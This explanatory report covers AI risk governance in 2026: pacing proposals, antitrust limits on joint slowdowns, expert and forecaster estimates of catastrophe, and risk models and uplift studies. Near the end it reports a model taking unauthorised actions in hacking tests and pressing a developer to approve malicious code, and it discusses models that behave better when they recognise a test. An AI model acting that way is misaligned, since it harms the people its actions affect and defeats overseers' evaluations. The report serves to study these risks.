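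These clauses make sense if the rival's release has already done the damage, because strict safeguards would then inconvenience users and protect hardly anyone. They are harder to defend if each release adds its own danger. They also let the least careful company set the standard. If one company releases a model with no safeguards, every company with a clause like OpenAI's could reduce its own safeguards to slightly more than none, provided it judged that the overall risk would barely change.

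### The dispute over pacing

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

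His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access that an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

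Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believes that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. In the hypothetical case, his view implies that testing has become more productive, so the same delay prevents more harm.

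OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that progress should be slower than it could be, and accepted that safety work has significant costs. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Musk wants competitors to spend a week or two reviewing each other's new models, because they understand the technology better than officials do and have an incentive to find faults. They also have an incentive to exaggerate them, which his proposal would have to address.

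Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, refused to join. He argues that each company already has the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models safely. Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, quotes his main reason: "People won’t want to use agents that are misaligned with them". Companies also face legal liability for harm. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also thinks market forces are enough and wants no new laws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reports that he advised AI companies to "run as fast as they can".

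Zuckerberg is right that customers punish an agent that ignores their instructions, but they have less reason to punish one that harms somebody else, and a criminal wants an agent that does exactly as it is told. Askell and colleagues add that customers often cannot judge how safe a complex AI system is. Liability helps deter harm to outsiders, but a company cannot pay more than it has. If the hypothetical company is worth $100 billion, a $1 trillion catastrophe can cost its owners at most $100 billion. If waiting lowers the chance of that catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points, the reduction is worth $15 billion to the public but only $1.5 billion to the owners, less than the $2 billion of revenue they would lose.

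President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), he called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China and asked why companies would want rules that could bankrupt them. His adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump still backed the voluntary White House Accord later that month.

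### The argument about China

The argument that American companies cannot slow down because Chinese companies will not is partly about safety and partly about power. An American official might worry about a Chinese model even if it were as safe as an American one, because China's government could gain military or economic influence from it. A calculation that counts only deaths and consumer benefits leaves out that influence.

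Amodei accepts part of the argument about China. He opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States has a large enough lead to take precautions, and he wants to protect that lead with tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. If American companies are eight months ahead, a six-month delay would leave them two months ahead, while a delay of a few weeks would barely reduce their lead. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than a short one, and people who disagree about the size of the lead will disagree about how long a pause is acceptable.

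Amodei also hopes for agreements with China, and the Associated Press's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* ranks them by how hard he thinks each would be. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Joint rules for testing models before release would be harder, followed by a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and then a general slowdown. He compares the speed limit with Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. However, counting missiles is easier than checking how a company uses its computers. The proposal was also poorly received in China, which called it a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

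### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, for instance by favouring audits that small competitors cannot afford. According to *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026), a Korean report drawing on the Financial Times, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI's spending roughly doubled to $2.22 million.

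Critics who want more regulation share the suspicion. Karpf observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would decide how fast the technology advances.

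Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies build faster, and Meta benefits from an open market for models. Almost everybody in the dispute stands to gain from their own position, so the content of the proposals is better evidence than the motives behind them. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both would work against regulatory capture, although the draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress would have overridden some state laws.

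### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American competition law may forbid the cooperation that would solve the collective action problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some agreements, including most deals between competitors to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could look like such a deal. Even if a court did weigh the benefits and harms, it might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

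A company that pauses by itself runs little legal risk because it has agreed to nothing. Companies that join a formal pact run the most. Felstead considers it easier to defend an intermediate arrangement in which each company separately hires the same auditor and pauses when the auditor's tests require it. But the promises, checks and penalties that would make companies trust a pact would also prove to a court that the pact exists.

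Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies behind them on 18 September. They claim that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that slowing down would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone or asking Congress for rules. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, notes that their position closely resembles Zuckerberg's. The case may depend on whether publicly praising a competitor's proposal amounts to an agreement, since the essay described limits that the companies had yet to negotiate.

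Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies need not wait for one. Republican Senator Josh Hawley ruled out an exemption for such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Felstead notes that a law requiring every developer to stop at a given threshold would avoid most of the difficulty, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

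By the end of November, Amodei was focusing on legislation. His second essay proposes requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a way to pace frontier AI development as a whole. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Anthropic also took some steps alone. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and may lengthen the wait. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. A six-week delay to the hypothetical model would cost the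 public about $2.3 billion, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.23 percentage points. That figure would be the same if a rival offered an equivalent model, but Anthropic's competitors could use the six weeks to win its customers.

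## Estimating the chance of catastrophe from expert judgment

The hypothetical company can calculate how much a delay must reduce the chance of catastrophe to be worthwhile, but it has no past frequency from which to estimate that chance. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, whereas no AI system has yet killed 100,000 people.

The company can learn only a little from the absence of a catastrophe. Suppose developers had released 100 comparable models safely. The chance of that happening would have been about 5% if each release had carried a 3% risk, and 37% if each had carried a 1% risk. From this record, the company could rule out a 20% risk per release, but it could hardly distinguish 1% from 0.01%. Past models may also be a poor guide to stronger ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that a trend in deaths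 caused by AI so far would probably suggest a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology rather than the future systems that people worry about.

Companies and governments therefore ask experts for their judgment. Even a causal model of a disaster usually relies on expert judgment for some of its links.

### The Delphi study of 2026

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing unintended goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

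For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce these risks. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for the five risks that the experts considered most severe overall.

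| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralised power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the cause is misuse, an accident or a misaligned system. The interval around its 21.5% average shows how much that average might change with a different sample of similar experts. Individual answers varied far more, and the experts disagreed most about how many points to give the catastrophic level.

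Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. With mitigation, all 24 stayed at or above 5%, but only five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

The difference between the two scenarios is more useful to the hypothetical company than either figure alone, because it resembles the risk that could be averted. For dangerous capabilities, the difference is about ten percentage points. If the harms were equally severe, six months of testing by one company would have to achieve about a tenth of that reduction to reach the 1% break-even probability. But the full reduction would take the efforts of governments and organisations everywhere. Saeri and colleagues also left the mitigations vague to avoid steering the answers, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

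The experts agreed more about who should deal with the risks. On a five-point scale of responsibility, developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received a 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. For most risks, the developers' rating met Saeri and colleagues' test for consensus, which required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. The experts agreed less about firms that supply data and computing power, partly because they disagreed about how far responsibility extends along a supply chain.

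### What the Delphi percentages leave out

Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts they surveyed may be more worried than most. Some volunteered through a public form, and only 163 of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. People who think the risks of AI are exaggerated have little reason to answer three rounds of questions about them. The experts also rated only their own fields, where they may be especially concerned.

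The financial and death thresholds for catastrophic harm are far apart. At $10 million per death, the financial threshold of $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, but the death threshold is one million. The hypothetical catastrophe, with 100,000 deaths, would count only as "severe" unless it also caused more than $100 billion in financial losses or met another criterion.

The harm need not come from a single event either. According to MIT FutureTech's chart of the results, experts estimated how likely each level of harm was to occur "over the next 5 years". Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, losses would total about $100 billion over five years, although AI is responsible for only part of them. An expert who added up losses this way could give a high probability without expecting anything most people would call a catastrophe.

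The study also did not collect estimates of the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 percentages referred to the same event, it would be 10%. The true figure could be almost anywhere between the two, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

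### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. FRI says in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that it ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In a follow-up post, Hadshar and FRI say that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to persuade each other.

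The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, and few people changed their minds.

In spring 2023 FRI tried again with 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites estimates of 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the worried group, a 250-fold difference. The worried participants gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Koçak and colleagues observe that months of discussion produced little convergence. This is discouraging because the participants had far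 more time to understand each other than a company's board members are likely to have.

### How much of the gap comes from the question

Some of the apparent disagreement disappears when people answer the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey that asked experts about events of very different sizes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters are not simply more optimistic about AI than experts. The public gave 35%.

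The survey also defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall estimates of the chance of one caused by AI as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The next table combines these figures with those from the 2022 tournament to show how much each part of a question can change the answer.

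| What changes | Higher estimate | Lower estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the event: 50 deaths or $100 billion, against a tenth of humanity (experts, by 2050) | 62% | 2% | 31 |
| Date: 2050 against 2030 (experts, a tenth of humanity) | 2% | 0.3% | About 7 |
| Speed of AI progress to 2030: rapid against slow (experts, a tenth of humanity by 2050) | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| People asked: AI experts against superforecasters (extinction by 2100) | 3% | 0.38% | About 8 |

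The number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe makes the largest difference and probably explains much of the gap between the Delphi study and the tournament. Saeri and colleagues note that the tournament's estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 were only 0.01–0.35%, but its threshold was about 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the Delphi study. The Delphi study also reports averages, while the FRI figures are medians, which a few very high answers affect much less. Asking people to spread points over five levels may also have encouraged them to give some points to every level.

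Sceptics and worried experts can agree more about AI risk when they consider longer time spans. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within 1,000 years. The two groups disagree partly about when the danger will arrive, which matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to wait six months.

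Even so, the tournament's participants differed by a factor of eight on the same question about the same date. Superforecasters have the better general record, but they may be less reliable about AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that they gave an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that later happened, compared with 24.6% from the experts. The experts' estimates of catastrophe by 2050 are five times higher if progress is rapid, so forecasters who underestimate how fast AI improves probably underestimate the risk too, although they could still be right that people will keep it under control.

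AI systems now make such forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a group of frontier models that search the web each week and submit probabilities with reasons. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, the models put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to unusual ones. The models can also read earlier human forecasts online, so their agreement with the experts is only weak evidence that the experts are right.

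### Combining estimates that disagree

Suppose the hypothetical company asks three experts how much six months of testing would lower the chance of catastrophe. They answer 0.01, 1 and 20 percentage points. The company needs one number to compare with its break-even probability, and it could get one in several ways.

| Method | Calculation | Result | Expected harm prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
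| Mean | (0.01 + 1 + 20) / 3 | 7.0% | $70 billion | Wait |
| Median | The middle answer | 1% | $10 billion | Neither |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 0.01 × 1 × 20 | 0.58% | $5.8 billion | Release |

The same three answers can therefore support waiting, releasing now or having no preference between the two, depending on how they are combined. The mean depends almost entirely on the highest answer. If the most optimistic expert lowered their answer from 0.01% to 0.001%, the mean would stay at 7.0%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.27%. If that expert answered zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others answered.

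The mean is the right choice if the company thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct and wants to maximise expected value. It then faces a one-in-three chance that testing prevents $200 billion of expected harm, which outweighs the other two possibilities. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects that means are misleading when estimates span several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he considers it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. That fairly describes the world we probably live in, but the company's expected losses also include the large losses it could suffer in an unlikely one.

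A geometric mean makes more sense when experts interpret the same evidence differently and the company does not want one extreme answer to dominate. Statisticians often apply it to odds instead of probabilities, which gives 0.63% for the three experts, still below the break-even. As a form of logarithmic pooling, it has the advantage of giving the same result whether the experts account for new shared evidence before or after their answers are combined.

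The calculation changes again if the experts have separate evidence. In an example from Lohn, two experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If both have read the same articles, logarithmic pooling gives about 17%. If each has independent evidence and started from even odds, both have found reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely, and combining those reasons gives 0.15 × 0.2 / (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.8), or 4.2%. If instead the 15% and 20% measure only their evidence for a catastrophe, and they have no evidence against one, Lohn's method gives a combined "Belief" of 32%.

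Lohn uses these terms because a single probability can hide ignorance. If you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you know that the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Someone who answers "one in three", based on the sides they have seen, hides that range. Similarly, one expert might say 25% after thorough study, and another might say it with almost no evidence. Research could change the second expert's answer much more, so the distinction matters to a company that is considering more tests. Lohn admits that the different rules for combining such judgments can give strange and varied results, so analysts still have to choose a method.

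### Whether these probabilities should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of extinction risk from AI, because forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no reliable theory from which to calculate. Asteroid risk can be estimated because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI forecasters can only guess, and that precise numbers make their guesses look like measurements.

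An expert's good record on elections can't show whether their 1% estimate for a rare disaster should have been far lower. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. Yet showing with 95% confidence that the other was better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. They also suspect that experts' estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it.

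Their conclusion is partly political. They argue that restricting AI burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast, so a government owes those people a better justification than an expert's intuition. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they do not object to private companies using the forecasts.

The usual reply is that any decision implies a probability. If the hypothetical company accepts the values in its calculation and maximises expected value, releasing now implies that it puts the avertable risk below 1%, and waiting implies that it puts the risk above 1%. The company has to choose even if it refuses to write a number down, and colleagues can challenge a written estimate more easily than an unspoken one. A legislature that permits or forbids the release is in the same position.

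This reply is correct, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. It also depends on a particular way of deciding. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, and someone who follows that rule can allow a release without believing that the avertable risk is below 1%. Someone else might put the burden on the company that creates the danger, and neither rule can be derived from the forecasts.

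Narayanan and Kapoor make a weaker argument when they add that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a restriction would raise it. Another pointed out that an overall probability of doom does not show how much a policy would change that probability. This criticism also applies to many forecasters.

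The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further and argues that it is baseless to claim AI will probably surpass people by 2030. Her reason is that nobody can specify the operations by which machines would build something smarter than us. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, objects that by the same standard, nobody could forecast any invention before knowing how to make it.

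### A warning that nobody can check in advance

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risks" within six to 12 months.

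In an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano saw "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his three-year estimate, which assumes that AI companies take no active steps. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke as a private citizen.

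The board member's warning is informative because he gives reasons for it and proposes a response. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI's recent results in mathematics had influenced him. He argues that a company that slowed down for safety could lose its methods to a rival that did not. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to 12 months. Engineers can check how secure a company is, even if nobody can verify his 10% estimate.

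Waiting will not easily settle the figure either. Suppose a reader thinks the true risk for the year is equally likely to be Christiano's 10% or a sceptic's 1%. If the year passes without a takeover, the reader should still give Christiano's figure a 48% chance of being right, because that outcome was likely under either figure. If a takeover does happen, the evidence will come too late to be useful.

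Events closer in time can provide more evidence. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find such events, and produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers could change people's views of AI risk. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence could serve the same purpose. If the sceptic put that chance at 1% and development did not slow, a year without superintelligence would lower the reader's confidence in Christiano's view from 50% to about 40%.

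## Estimating harm from models, experiments and incidents

An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% is summing up a long series of events in a single estimate. The hypothetical company could break that estimate into parts by building a risk model, which lays out the causal steps from an AI system's abilities to a harm and gives a number or range for each step. Its staff could then debate one step at a time and draw some of the numbers from experiments and past incidents.

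### How a risk model works

Ransomware is a convenient example because criminals used it long before they had AI. An analyst chooses a scenario, here attacks on medium-sized businesses, and lists the steps an attacker must complete. The analyst estimates the harm without AI and how AI changes each step, then calculates a new total. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
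|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 45 |
| Harm per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total harm a year | $100 million | $225 million |

AI makes attempts 50% more common and 50% more likely to succeed. These two effects multiply, so total harm rises by 125%, or $125 million a year.

The 2% success rate is itself the product of the chances of success at each step. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting into the network, a 50% chance of spreading through it, a 50% chance of locking the important files and a 40% chance of doing lasting damage before the victim restores its backups. If AI raises only the chance of getting in, to 30%, the success rate becomes 3%. Even if AI made getting in certain, the success rate would rise only to 10%, because most attacks would still fail at a later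 step.

The total depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the success rate with AI could be from 2% to 6%, the added harm ranges from $50 million to $350 million a year. If the number of attempts could also be from 1,200 to 2,000 and the harm per attack from $3 million to $8 million, the estimate ranges from a $28 million reduction in yearly harm to an $860 million increase. The factors are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest at once, so analysts often run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each factor from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times to see which totals are common and which are rare.

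None of these totals would settle the company's decision, since even $860 million is less than a twentieth of the model's $20 billion annual benefit. The company needs a separate risk model for the feared catastrophe. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that some group tries to kill 100,000 people with a weapon, a 50% chance that the group gets substantial help from the AI despite the safeguards, a 40% chance that the group then makes a working weapon, and a 50% chance that the weapon kills that many people. If the group would fail without the AI's help, the chance of catastrophe is the product of these four estimates, or 3%.

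Six months of testing can't change what the group wants, but it can improve the safeguards. By the chain's estimates, waiting is worthwhile if testing lowers the group's chance of getting help from 50% to below about 33%. Halving that chance would reduce the overall risk to 1.5%, but lowering it only to 40% would reduce the risk to 2.4%, too small a reduction to justify the wait.

Engineers can measure how often a model refuses a dangerous request, but an attacker can ask more than once. OpenAI measured refusal rates of 59% for Sol and 91.5% for Astra. At those rates, an attacker who made ten independent requests would almost certainly get past Sol at least once, and would have a 59% chance of doing so with Astra. A real attacker might do better by learning from each refusal, or worse if the company closed the account after three refusals.

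### Risk models with real data

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, describes only a small number of publications that researchers can build on. One of the most detailed, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine risk models of cyberattacks, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state stealing secrets. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. The attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and the baseline figures come from past cases, police forces, government agencies and security companies.

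To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve a particular test problem. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. They covered only ransomware attacks on small businesses, a scenario that alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds.

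With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Murray and colleagues had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference. Harm fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, but this is partly an artefact of the simulated experts' estimates. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which removed some of the rare, very costly attacks and lowered the average.

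In the small-business scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Once the computer had multiplied everything together, the humans' estimate of the increase in harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The humans' average was higher than at least three-quarters of the results in their own simulation, so a few very costly possibilities accounted for much of the expected harm, and a company that planned for a typical result would underestimate it.

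Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could find where they disagree, which may currently be the best reason to build a risk model. They also assume that attackers can use all of the AI's dangerous abilities, as if it had no safeguards, so the hypothetical company can't use their method to estimate how much harm a better filter would prevent.

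*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, adapts a method from industries such as nuclear power, in which assessors look for hazards and trace the steps by which each could cause harm. A workbook guides the assessors and records their reasoning. The method can cover far more than cyberattacks, but two teams could fill in the same workbook with very different numbers. One reason, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), is that experts may overrate the likelihood of a failure that has recently been in the news.

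Omissions are harder to notice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to the cyber study, aims to map all possible risk scenarios for an AI model, but the estimate of total risk leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study can replace a guess about one link in a risk model with a measurement. Researchers usually divide people at random into a group with AI and a group without it, give both the same task and compare the results. The tasks have to be safe substitutes for dangerous ones.

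The first studies in biology tested knowledge and planning. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 and the internet scored less than one point higher on a ten-point scale than those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. In 2025 Anthropic found that people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people without it. The later model was much stronger, but the groups were small, and writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out.

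In summer 2025, the research group Active Site directly tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. It set 153 novices tasks like those involved in producing a virus and gave about half of them access to the AI models of the time. About four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6%). A trial with so few successes could easily miss a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling results across these tasks, Active Site estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

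That range is wide enough to support either releasing now or waiting in the hypothetical case. Suppose the dangerous group would have a 20% chance of making a working weapon without AI, instead of no chance at all. If the AI multiplied that chance by 0.74, it would hinder the group. If it multiplied the chance by 1.4, the chance would rise to 28%. Testing that halved the group's chance of getting help would then avert only 0.3 percentage points of risk, and the company should release now. With a multiplier of 2.62, the same testing would avert 1.2 points, and the company should wait.

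Studies in cybersecurity have been just as mixed. In 2024 Meta asked 62 of its employees, about half of them security experts, to try a hacking exercise with and without its Llama 3 model, and found no significant improvement with the model. The same year, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent personalised fraudulent emails to volunteers, who clicked the link in 54% of those written by AI, the same rate as for those written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. AI can write such emails far more cheaply than experts can, so it may increase the number of attempts more than their chance of success.

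All of these results are for models from 2025 or earlier. According to Murray and colleagues, GPT-4o could solve 12.5% of the Cybench puzzles in May 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% by autumn 2025. Stronger models can overturn a finding of little uplift, so it is more likely to become outdated than a finding of large uplift, which could still change if safeguards improve.

### From test scores to real harm

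Companies can run automated tests in hours or days, but estimating harm from the scores requires several further assumptions. Murray and colleagues found no suitable test of how well AI deceives people, so they used scores on technical tasks even for steps that depend on fooling an employee. They ranked the Cybench puzzles by how long the fastest human team took, although a tedious puzzle can take a long time without being difficult. Test scores also don't show how many criminals will use the model, or whether defenders will use it first to repair their own software.

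Developers may also train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on the tests without improving the behaviour the tests are meant to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this makes companies' alignment results hard to interpret, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control.

Harm is harder to estimate when a model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it detects a test. If it detects 80% of tests, it will misbehave in only 1% of all tests. A new version that detected 96% would misbehave in 0.2% and appear five times as safe, even if its behaviour outside tests had not changed.

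Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs during hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model pressed a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they recognised the test. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had already raised the concern that test recognition affected the results of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

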